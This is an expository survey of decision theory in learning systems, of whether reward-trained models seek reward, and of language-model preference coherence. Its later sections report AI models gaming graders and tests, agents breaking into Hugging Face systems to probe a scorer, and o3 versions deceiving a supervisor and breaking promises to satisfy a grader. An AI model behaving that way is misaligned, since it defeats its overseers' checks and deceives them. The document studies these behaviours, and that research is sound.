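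Bell and colleagues connect this with the doctrine of ratifiability in philosophical decision theory. A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it takes has the highest expected reward, given the environment that the policy produces. They prove that if a value-based learner's estimates become accurate, its choices become greedy and its policy settles down, the final policy is ratifiable. Taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem, so no such learner can converge to the optimum. The proof requires the learner to explore enough. A learner that stopped trying both boxes early on could keep taking one box because it never found out the reward for taking both.

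Ratifiable policies are closely related to stable predictors. A stable predictor has the lowest loss on the data it produces, and a ratifiable policy takes the actions with the highest reward in the environment it produces.

| | Newspaper forecast | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Best under the conditions it creates | 0.4, with a loss of 0.24 | Both boxes, with a reward of 5 |
| Best overall | 0, with a loss of 0.20 | One box, with a reward of 10 |
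| Procedure that leads to the first | Retraining on recorded outcomes | Estimating the reward of each action |
| Procedure that can lead to the second | Comparing forecasts by their loss after publication | Comparing whole policies by their reward |

Game theory has a similar pair of concepts. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is best given what the others do. In a *Stackelberg* game, one player commits to a strategy first, taking the others' reactions into account. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* compares performative prediction with Stackelberg games, and Bell and colleagues do the same for their environments. They add that real drivers may not best-respond, so they let the environment respond to the policy in any way. People are likely to want different solutions in the two examples. The accurate forecast serves the newspaper's readers better, although its loss is higher,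 while almost anyone would prefer the policy that earns 10.

Sometimes the optimal policy is ratifiable but the learner fails to find it. In the Death in Damascus problem, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes wherever he predicts the traveller will be. Survival is worth 10. Tossing a fair coin is the best policy, with an average payoff of 5, and the only ratifiable one. A learner that always gives most of its probability to one action can never choose evenly, so it keeps switching between the cities.

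Learners that give similar probabilities to actions with similar estimates do better. Bell and colleagues tested such learners on a variant in which the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, and the learners converged reliably if their randomness decreased slowly enough. But they cycled through the moves in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same policy, where losing is ten times as bad as winning is good. Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem that has a ratifiable policy but on which such learners almost surely never settle.

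### The environment and the overseer

The same kind of learner will take one box if the predictor responds to the actual choice instead of the policy's probabilities and is right, say, 90% of the time. With Bell and colleagues' payoffs, one box then pays 9 on average and both boxes pay 6, whatever the policy is. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) found that an ordinary value-based learner chose the action with the highest expected utility in its versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. Bell and colleagues note that a predictor with fixed accuracy makes the problem an ordinary one for reinforcement learning. They consider their own version more realistic for AI because a program can choose at random while others know its probabilities from its code.

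Krueger and colleagues obtained another result that seems to conflict with the theorem. In their experiment, a value-based learner that considered only immediate rewards played the prisoner's dilemma against its past self, and in three of five runs it cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time. Cooperation is not ratifiable in this game, since defecting always earns half a point more. But the learner never stopped exploring, so it did not meet the theorem's condition that choices become greedy. It also switched between periods of cooperation and periods of defection, so cooperative moves tended to follow cooperative moves, and the estimated rewards of the two actions stayed almost equal. The learner behaved like an evidential reasoner because its present and past moves were correlated in its records, and the training method did not distinguish that correlation from a causal effect.

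A learner that assigns values to whole policies avoids the difficulty in Newcomb's problem, because it compares the policies' values, 10 and 5. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such learners come to choose what evidential decision theory recommends, but they don't know how practical this would be in large problems. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes Bell and colleagues' result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. It implements an agent for small problems that considers a set of probability distributions and chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across the set is highest, much as Wald's minimax rule guards against the worst state.

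The source of the reward can also affect which decision theory a learner acquires. Oesterheld (2019) studies an agent that tries to maximize a score from an overseer, who calculates the expected utility of each action. He works out when the agent's behaviour is described by its own decision theory and when by the overseer's. Suppose the overseer cannot look into the opaque box and scores each answer by its expected payoff. An evidential overseer will score taking one box higher, while a causal overseer will score taking both higher, and training on these scores will reinforce the choice the overseer favours. Language models often learn from scores that people or other models give to their answers, so they could acquire a decision theory in this way without facing a predictor.

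A loss or reward does not determine a decision theory by itself, since changing only the training method changed the behaviour in Krueger and colleagues' tests. The training method alone isn't enough either, because a value-based learner takes one box or two depending on what the predictor responds to.

### What language models answer

In December 2024, Oesterheld and several colleagues published a set of Newcomb-like questions for language models. According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a forum post about a later test, the group found that models with greater general ability, and models that reasoned better about decision theory, were more likely to favour taking one box.

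Tests of this kind separate capability questions, which have correct answers, from attitude questions, on which the theories disagree. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, publishes results for DTBench, a benchmark with 407 capability questions on which random guessing would score 40%. It excludes attitude questions from the score but records how often a model agrees with evidential decision theory. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives examples of both. One attitude question is whether to cooperate with an exact copy of oneself in a prisoner's dilemma. One capability question is whether Alice, who is about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, should buy and wear a sleep mask.

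In an informal test of Newcomb's problem in June 2025, every model chose one box. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* repeated the test with models from early 2026 and added the *smoking lesion* problem, in which a condition causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Causal decision theory recommends smoking. Evidential decision theory, on the usual reading, recommends abstaining, because smoking would be evidence of the condition. As the title indicates, the models took one box and smoked.

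Neither theory in its simple form recommends both answers, but *functional decision theory* does. It tells choosers to act as though they were setting the output of their decision procedure. The predictor also had to work out that output, but the lesion has no connection with it. In another forum post, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 answers when asked which theory they preferred.

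This agreement is weak evidence about how the models make decisions. Both puzzles are famous, and much of the writing that favours functional decision theory is on the public internet. A model could have learned a popular answer to each puzzle separately, or which theory AI researchers on certain forums prefer. The correlation with capability is also ambiguous, since a more capable model may reason better about the problem or remember more of what people wrote about it.

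*Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the documentation for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, discusses a question about whether an assistant must warn a user after noticing that her program will train an agent to follow causal rather than evidential decision theory. The model answered "no" all four times, which counts as the causal answer. But as the review observes, the answer depends on more than the model's preferred decision theory. A model might, for example, answer "no" because it sees no duty to raise the subject at all.

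A model's choices in games are better evidence than its opinions about theories, but they can also be ambiguous. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* measures the similarity of two models partly by how often they agree on Newcomb-like questions, where two random responders would agree 34.1% of the time. It reports that signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate. An evidential reasoner would cooperate with a similar player because its own choice is evidence about the other's. A model that had learned a norm of helping its own kind would also cooperate. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by keeping the other player similar in character but fixing its move in advance by a coin toss, which would remove the evidential reason to cooperate but leave the norm in place.

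The Kimi experiment is the most direct evidence that training affects a language model's decision theory. After reinforcement learning in prisoner's dilemmas against a twin, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 was 3.4 times as likely as before to call causal decision theory correct, in a test with 1,000 samples. This shift fits Bell and colleagues' analysis, in which a policy that plays against a copy of itself is ratifiable only if it is a Nash equilibrium, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defecting. But their theorem covers value-based learners, and they left for later work the methods that adjust a policy directly, which are common in language-model training. The experiment also measured a stated opinion, so the model may have come to decide differently, or it may have learned to defect and then named the theory that best fits defection.

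## Whether a system trained on reward seeks reward

Reinforcement learning changed what Kimi K2.6 said about decision theory, and it could only do so by changing the network's weights. *Policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a policy directly, work as follows. In situation $s$, a policy with weights $w$ gives each possible action $a$ a probability $\pi_w(a\mid s)$. The policy picks an action, a scoring procedure returns a reward $R$, and the training program applies the update

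$$w\leftarrow w+\eta\,R\,\nabla_w\ln\pi_w(a\mid s).$$

The gradient gives the direction in which the chosen action becomes more likely. The reward determines how far the weights move in that direction, and a negative reward reverses the step. Since the reward and the step size $\eta$ appear only as a product, doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\eta$.

Suppose a machine at the factory gate has a single weight $w$ and accepts a batch with probability $1/(1+e^{-w})$. At $w=0$, that probability and the gradient of its logarithm are both 0.5. If the machine accepts a batch and the reward is 4, a step size of 0.1 raises the weight by 0.1 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the probability of accepting the next batch rises to about 0.55. A reward of −4 would have lowered it to about 0.45. The training procedure uses the reward to change the weight, but the machine never receives the reward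 as an input. When training ends, engineers can delete the scoring procedure, and the machine will keep accepting batches with whatever probability it has reached.

The training program, however, does climb towards higher reward on average, because

$$\nabla_w\sum_a\pi_w(a\mid s)\,R(a)=\sum_a\pi_w(a\mid s)\,R(a)\,\nabla_w\ln\pi_w(a\mid s).$$

The left side is the slope of the expected reward, and the right side is the average of the possible updates before the program multiplies them by the step size. If the reward is 4 for accepting and 1 for rejecting, both sides equal 0.75 for the gate machine at $w=0$. Reward is therefore the objective of the training procedure, whether or not the resulting policy has an objective. Hubinger and colleagues drew this distinction in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They considered networks that learn to search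 for ways to achieve an objective of their own, and warned that this objective may differ from the training objective.

### Turner's argument

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, claims that very capable systems trained on reward will not come to value it mainly for its own sake, contrary to the common expectation that they will pursue it. He also claims that rewards do not express how good outcomes are. To make the first claim precise, he calls a system a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

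Suppose someone trains a robot to tidy up by pressing a button, which triggers a weight update, whenever the robot drops litter in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led to the action, such as recognizing litter and reaching for it. The robot may later find out what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, the update would make it press the button more often and tidy less, so a robot that cares about tidiness has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner thinks people usually refrain from stimulating their own reward systems for a similar reason. A robot whose early decisions were based on thoughts about reward could develop differently, because the presses would strengthen those thoughts too.

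One could object that training keeps whatever gets a lot of reward. Turner replies that evolution favoured organisms that spread their genes but did not produce people whose goal is to do so. Training also favours pursuing anything that reliably accompanies reward as strongly as it favours pursuing reward itself, as with the blue crates at the factory gate.

Some learning methods are mathematically guaranteed to find the policy with the highest reward, but only if the learner explores thoroughly. A robot that explored this way, trying every action at least once, would soon destroy itself. Turner concludes that these theorems don't apply to real systems.

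Turner's second claim is that a utility function ranks outcomes, whereas a reward changes a network. For example, designers sometimes give a robot small rewards for moving towards the litter because this speeds up learning, even though nobody benefits when the robot is merely close to it. Turner is right about how the update works, but a reward can also measure what someone values. If the gate machine's reward is the factory's costs with the sign reversed, training moves the machine towards lower expected costs for the factory. The same number is then a utility for the factory and helps determine the size of each update to the network. But we can't assume that the network takes on the factory's scale of values.

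*Models Don't "Get Reward"* (Ringer, 2022) restates Turner's argument by comparing training on reward to telling 100 dogs to sit, breeding from those that do and killing the rest. People often think of reward as a biscuit given to a dog for sitting, but here the breeding eventually produces dogs that sit on command without any dog ever getting a biscuit. The comparison suits population-based training, which copies successful learners, better than it suits the gate machine, where the program adjusts one set of weights a little at a time. In both cases, though, the reward acts on the weights from outside.

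Ringer also infers that a model cannot learn the goal of getting more reward, because reward is never part of its input. This doesn't follow, since a student can aim for a high mark in an exam even if she will never learn the result, provided she knows what marks are and can guess what the examiner wants.

### An agent that ran past the coin

Ringer's main example is an experiment that Langosco and colleagues published in 2022. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the agent is rewarded for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran to the right end instead of going to the coin.

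This became a standard example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal. Unlike with the failures that Vapnik's theory covers, more levels of the same kind would not have helped, because running right and reaching the coin earned the same reward in every one. The problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, mention a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of signs of the disease.

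The standard remedy is to include training cases in which the two goals require different actions. If the coin appears in many places, an agent that always runs right will lose reward. But as Højmark and colleagues point out, this remedy may fail when the unintended goal is reward itself, because an agent that correctly works out what earns reward will get it wherever the coin is. To distinguish such an agent from one that pursues the coin, we would have to move the reward away from the coin and tell the agent that it had moved.

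| What the agent is after | Coin at the right end | Coin in the middle | Coin in the middle, reward now at the left wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | Right end | Middle | Middle |
| The right end | Right end | Right end | Right end |
| Reward | Right end | Middle | Left wall, if it knows of the change |

The CoinRun agent behaved as the second row predicts. Nobody could have used the last column to test the agent, because it could learn of the change only through more training. But a language model can read or infer what someone will reward.

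### Systems that do follow reward

Turner's critics reply that a training method with no concept of reward can still produce a network that tracks reward. Suppose one of two levers pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and before each pull there is a 5% chance that they swap. A network without memory that trains only while the left lever is better will learn to pull left, and if its weights are then fixed, it will keep pulling left after a swap. A network that receives its past payouts as inputs and trains through many swaps can learn to change levers in response to those payouts. After a long run of payouts on the left, the probability that the left lever will be better on the next pull is 0.93. One failure lowers this to 0.75 and a second to 0.44, so the best policy is to change levers after two failures in a row.

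A network can learn to do this without any further change to its weights, much as Mikulik and colleagues' networks learned to match Bayesian bandit players. It then behaves as if it seeks reward, although the program that trained it only multiplied gradients by rewards. The lever task doesn't test whether the network would prefer a faked payout signal to a real payout.

Other systems calculate expected reward while they act. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, searches through possible continuations and chooses moves largely by their estimated chance of winning. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting his essay to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the environment, so AlphaGo is not a counterexample. It also isn't a clear case of reward optimization in his sense, because its search covers only board positions and does not include ways to alter the record of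 who won.

A more serious problem for Turner's argument is that reward and the intended task rarely coincide throughout training. Suppose a coding model is trained on 100 tasks, and the automatic tests for 5 of them are broken and reject correct programs. A model that always writes correct programs can earn reward on at most 95 tasks, while one that works out what each test will accept can earn it on all 100. Training therefore favours the second model. Højmark and colleagues similarly expect training to favour models that track the *grader*, the automatic process that scores a model's outputs, because this works in almost any environment.

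This doesn't make a reward-seeking model inevitable, since a model could also earn reward on all 100 tasks through a habit of writing in the expected answers whenever a test looks broken. But that habit has to fit each kind of broken test, whereas a model that reasons about graders can apply the same reasoning to tests it hasn't seen before.

Language models also differ from Turner's tidying robot because they are trained on text about reward, graders and reinforcement learning before their own reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward can occur early enough for updates to strengthen them. Turner acknowledged in the essay that he had not yet analysed this case. He has since said he considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly because of this earlier training.

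### Reward as evidence

A learner could also use reward throughout its life without pursuing it. de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, develops this idea for humans and other animals. He starts from *temporal-difference learning*, in which a learner keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the future reward to expect from each situation. When situation $s$ leads to reward $r$ and a new situation $s'$, the learner adds the surprise

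$$\delta=r+V(s')-V(s)$$

to its estimate for $s$. Suppose a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese with a reward of 1. If all its estimates were zero, the surprise is 1 and the value of the sound rises to 1. The next time, the cheese is no surprise and the estimate stays the same.

In this theory, reward is both the signal that corrects the estimates and what the agent tries to get. De Font-Reaulx argues that nothing in us can be both. If we pursued the signal, the best life would consist of pressing a button that produces it, which people call *wireheading*, and science and love would only be ways to trigger it. If reward were the achievement of sophisticated goals, such as proving a theorem, we would need to explain how we acquired those goals. The natural explanation is that we learned them, but learning needs a target, and the goals were supposed to supply it.

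His solution is to separate the two jobs by treating a reward signal as evidence about a hidden quantity, *basic value*, just as a signal from the retina is evidence about how far away something is. Suppose an animal thinks a fruit is equally likely to be nourishing or not. If nourishing fruit tastes sweet 90% of the time and other fruit 30%, a sweet taste raises the probability of "nourishing" to 0.75. But if the animal knows it has eaten something that makes everything taste sweet, the taste is equally likely either way and the probability stays at 0.5. An animal that pursued sweetness itself would look for more of that substance, whereas one that treats sweetness as evidence would gain nothing from it.

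Unlike Wald's inspector, who is unsure about the state but takes the losses as given, this animal is partly unsure about the losses. De Font-Reaulx notes that ordinary temporal-difference learning still finds the right values if the signal is correct on average, at least in problems small enough for the values to be stored in a table. It fails if the signal is systematically wrong, for example if it responds to sugar when what matters is healthy food.

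The proposal explains how an agent could learn from reward and still refuse to wirehead. It works only if the agent observes the reward signal and has some other information about when to distrust it. Without that information, an agent that pursues basic value will behave like one that pursues the signal. The gate machine doesn't observe its rewards, so it can't treat them as evidence. A language model might form beliefs about what its graders reward and treat those beliefs as evidence of what its developers want. It would then respond to graders without valuing their approval.

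### Models that exploit their scorers

*Reward hacking* means scoring well in a way that the people who set the task did not intend. For example, a coding model may edit the tests its program has to pass. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in production training. According to Højmark and colleagues, the study shows that rewarding a model for unintended behaviour can lead to misaligned behaviour in situations unlike those in training. They attribute this to the model coming to treat the grader's approval as a target distinct from doing the task. *Inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, partly prevents this. The exploit still earns its reward, so the reward alone does not determine what the model learns from it.

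By 2026, exploits were frequent enough to interfere with measurements of what models can do. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

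The estimated horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted these attempts as failures, its standard practice, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Discarding the attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the figures robust and adds that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. (OpenAI's communications and legal teams reviewed METR's post before publication, though METR writes that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

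In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Many had tasks that, by mistake, were impossible to complete as intended. They also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and they put a lot of effort into getting round this check. A fixed habit would not explain this effort, since the check did not exist, so the agents were acting on a belief about how they would be scored.

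Højmark and colleagues also cite some evidence from inside the networks, reported in Anthropic's documentation for two of its models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found internal signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. For Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

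### Turner's rejoinder

Turner has replied that most of this evidence concerns a different phenomenon. The term "reward hacking" covers both finding an unintended solution, such as writing the expected outputs into a program, and raising the reward signal for its own sake, such as by overwriting the function that calculates it. His essay was about the second kind, and he thinks almost all the observed cases are of the first. He cites a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models very rarely altered their own reward function even when they could.

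He also doubts that a model's written reasoning can settle the matter. A model that writes about getting a high reward may only mean doing well, may be imitating what people have written about AI, or may want reward as a means to something else. Only a model that wants reward for its own sake would contradict his original claim.

The rejoinder is correct about exploits in general. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the belief-changing experiment by Højmark and colleagues, similarly distinguishes exploits from reward-seeking. A model may have learned to skip difficult tests without considering who scores them, and a model that thinks about its grader may behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

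The Hugging Face incident is harder to classify, because the agents also looked for ways to tamper with the scorer. If they only wanted to pass their tasks, tampering would have been a means to that end. Turner's strict category also leaves out a system that never touches the reward signal but always does what it expects the grader to reward. Such a system would be honest only when it expected the grader to reward honesty, which is worrying whether or not it values the signal for its own sake.

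### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a model seeks its grader's approval, its behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI used this prediction to measure *reward-seeking*, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt does not work well, because a model may disbelieve them or recognize a test. They instead trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that describe what the grader rewards but never show a model acting on it. Teaching one belief isn't enough either. A model that learns that graders reward a certain programming style may adopt it because it infers that users like the style too. The documents therefore also describe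 a second party, such as OpenAI's leadership, that wants the opposite. A second copy of the model trains on documents in which the two preferences trade places. If $R(G_f,D_{\neg f})$ is how often a model shows feature $f$ when it believes that the grader wants $f$ and the developer does not, the measure is

$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

A positive number means that the model sides with the grader.

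They applied the method to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it can complete its coding task only by using the tool. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Version of the model | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed |
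|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The change of belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and by about 68 in the late one. In a second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify reports, the effect was also much larger in the late version. In one case the model wrote in its reasoning that the leadership counted any broken promise as a failure and that the grader would run the tests, and it decided to deceive the supervisor.

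A broader test used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four versions of o3 and 14 sets of tasks, the models' average tendency to side with the grader rose during training, although the increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. Their responses to conflicts between other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed much less.

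Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. The method usually identified the right party, except that the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They then tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to tamper with the tests. For one style feature, the average shift in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Learning to exploit tests seems to increase reward-seeking, though by very different amounts in different models.

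The promise test comes close to Turner's own criterion. When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time and left the task unfinished, against the supposed wishes of the leadership. In those cases it gave up the task for the reward. When it held the opposite belief, it broke its promise 87% of the time. The first result could also be explained by the model simply valuing honesty, or by the many documents about honesty it had read making the promise more salient, but neither explains the second.

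This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can produce a system that follows what it thinks its grader rewards. The evidence comes from a single training run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways, although that would not easily explain why the late version reacted so much more strongly than the early one.

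### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The method does not show why a model seeks its grader's approval. The model might seek approval as an end in itself or to protect another aim, for example by avoiding retraining. These two kinds of model should respond differently to changes in their beliefs and opportunities.

| What drives the model | The grader rewards something other than the task | The model believes that nobody will use the score | The model can edit the score |
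|---|---|---|---|
| A habit of exploiting tests | No change | No change | Edits it only if this resembles an exploit it has learned |
| A wish to do the task | Does the task | Does the task | Leaves it alone |
| Approval as a means to another aim | Follows the grader | Stops following the grader | Edits it if the score affects that aim |
| The score itself | Follows the grader | Follows the grader | Edits it |

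The o3 results concern the first of these three situations and count against the top two rows as complete explanations of the late version's behavior. Testing the second situation would add the most information. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents saying that its scores lead to retraining, and another on documents saying that a computer records the scores and then deletes them unread. If only the first copy still followed the grader, it would probably be seeking the consequences of a good score. If both did, that would be evidence that they value the score itself, or that they follow graders out of habit, regardless of what a score leads to. Letting both copies edit the score would help distinguish such a habit from a desire for a high number.

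The experiment works only if the models believe the documents, and models already recognize simpler tests. When Højmark and colleagues stated a conflict between the user and the grader in the prompt, one model decided to side with the user because it thought graders would reward that. The researchers found no clear signs that models doubted the beliefs they had acquired from the documents, but they are unsure whether this will hold for more capable models, which might notice that someone has changed their beliefs and hide what they want.

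## Whether language models have consistent preferences

A language model might have aims besides pleasing a grader. Some researchers have asked models what they prefer across hundreds of subjects and checked whether a single utility function can describe the answers. Von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage required this kind of consistency from a rational chooser. Learning theory dropped the requirement, but a trained model might still meet it, whatever loss its makers used.

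Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid devastating the Earth. Their prompt presents two events as options A and B, asks which state of the world the model would prefer, and allows only a letter as the answer. They asked 23 models such questions, usually ten times each and with the options in both orders.

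### From choices to utilities

A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so Mazeika and colleagues fitted a *random-utility model*, in which the value of each outcome fluctuates. The utility of outcome $x$ is a random draw from a bell curve with mean $m_x$ and variance $v_x$, and the chooser takes whichever option has the higher draw. If the draws are independent, the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

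$$\Phi(z),\quad\text{with}\quad z=\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}.$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

Suppose a kayak has a mean of 1.0 and a horse a mean of 0.2, each with a variance of 0.5. The fraction is 0.8/1, and $\Phi(0.8)$ is about 0.79, so the language model should choose the kayak 79% of the time. If \$10 has a mean of −0.6 and the same variance, the language model should choose the horse over the \$10 in 79% of cases and the kayak over the \$10 in 95%. No means and variances can reproduce a cycle in which the language model usually chooses the kayak over the horse, the horse over the \$10 and the \$10 over the kayak.

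A program fits a mean and a variance for each outcome to match the recorded answers as closely as possible. With 500 outcomes, it can adjust 1,000 numbers, but there are 124,750 possible pairs, so the fitted values may not predict the answers for pairs left out of the fit.

For a single question, however, some utilities always fit. A language model computes a number $z$ for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and converts these numbers into probabilities. If it must answer A or B, the probability of A is

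$$\frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}}.$$

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a language model's probabilities for two answer letters follow the conditional logit, a random-utility model that economists have used since the 1970s. Any language model therefore has "utilities" for the two letters in one prompt. These count as preferences between outcomes only if each outcome keeps its utility when the options swap places or appear beside other alternatives. The models in that study were fairly coherent about economic content but still sensitive to both changes.

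### What improved with scale

Mazeika and colleagues ordered their models by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The fitted utilities predicted the choices of higher-scoring models more accurately. These models were also more decisive, and their preferences contained fewer cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss decided each pair.

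They then tested whether the models value gambles by expected utility. With the numbers above, an even chance of the kayak or the \$10 should have a utility of 0.2, the same as the horse. The average gap between a gamble's fitted utility and its expected utility shrank as models became more capable. The same happened when the models had to infer the probabilities themselves, for example when the gamble was a party winning an election and the outcomes were wins by its possible candidates. In that test, the correlation between exam accuracy and the gap was −0.68.

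This result is more informative than the fit alone, because the distances between the fitted utilities come from how often a model changes its answer, and the fitting does not ensure that those distances are suitable for weighing gambles. But a model that placed every gamble somewhere between that gamble's best and worst outcomes would also have a fairly small gap.

The larger models also did better on other tests. In 20 small scenarios, the value they gave a starting situation more closely matched the value of its likely outcomes, though this pattern disappeared when the stated probabilities were unrealistic. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activations. As with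 the Bayesian counts in the coin predictors, this doesn't show that the networks use the information to choose.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense" and that some of these are disturbing. They estimate that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They obtain such rates by fitting a curve $a\ln N+b$ to the utility of saving $N$ lives in each country. If two countries have the same $a$, one life in the first is worth $e^{(b_1-b_2)/a}$ lives in the second.

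A large exchange rate can come from a weak preference. If $a$ is 1 and the curves differ in height by 2.3, the rate is ten to one, and with variances of 0.5 a model would choose one life in the favoured country over one in the other 99% of the time. If $a$ is 0.1 and the heights differ by 0.23, the rate is still ten to one, but the model would make that choice only 59% of the time. A model whose choices depend little on the number of lives can therefore appear to value some people ten times as much as others.

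### When the model may decline to choose

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the forced choice had created the apparent ranking of nationalities. They gave GPT-4o pairs of countries from the same list of 11 and varied only the answer scale. With four answers, each favouring one country or the other, the model ranked some countries above others. When they added a fifth answer, "No preference", it chose that for every pair.

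The experiment shows that the ranking depends on the format, though it doesn't settle whether GPT-4o values the lives equally. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such preferences when asked directly. "No preference" could be an honest report of indifference or a polite answer that the model learned in training.

An appendix to *Utility Engineering* examines the effect of option order. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often chose A whichever outcome was listed there, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference when the prompt requires a choice. Averaging over both orders counts these cases as 50–50, which they found made the fitted utilities considerably better at predicting other choices. This improvement justifies the averaging but doesn't confirm their interpretation, since it would also occur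 if the model had a meaningless habit of picking one letter whenever two options were close.

They also varied the language, punctuation, phrasing and labels of the questions, and inserted long passages of software code before them. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained highly correlated across these changes. Khan and colleagues, by contrast, found that reversing the order of the answers in an opinion survey, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

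Both results can be correct. A correlation across outcomes that range from a kayak to an asteroid mostly reflects large differences in value, which a change of wording is unlikely to reverse. Close comparisons, which may include the relative value of lives in two countries, can change without affecting the correlation much.

### Cycles and broken ladders

Later studies looked for inconsistencies that a good overall fit can hide. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In the dilemmas, a runaway car must hit one of two people. GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it sacrificed the old woman rather than the athlete.

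Chawla and colleagues tested for *strong stochastic transitivity*, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. In nearly all cases, the models violated this condition more than random noise around a single ranking would explain, even when the wording and order of the prompt stayed fixed.

The test rules out models with the same amount of noise for every outcome, but Mazeika and colleagues allow the noise to differ. Suppose the utilities of A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 3.75, 0.25 and 0.25. A beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 92% of the time, and A beats C only 84% of the time. This violates strong transitivity even though each outcome has a single mean utility. The cycle in the car dilemma is harder to reconcile with their model, because no choice of variances can produce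 a stable cycle.

Chawla and colleagues propose as an explanation that a model switches between several consistent rankings. If it uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often, it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. They found that such mixtures often predicted choices better than a single ranking. In the moral dilemmas, one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B, while the mixture for DeepSeek-R1 14B was equivalent to about five equally common rankings.

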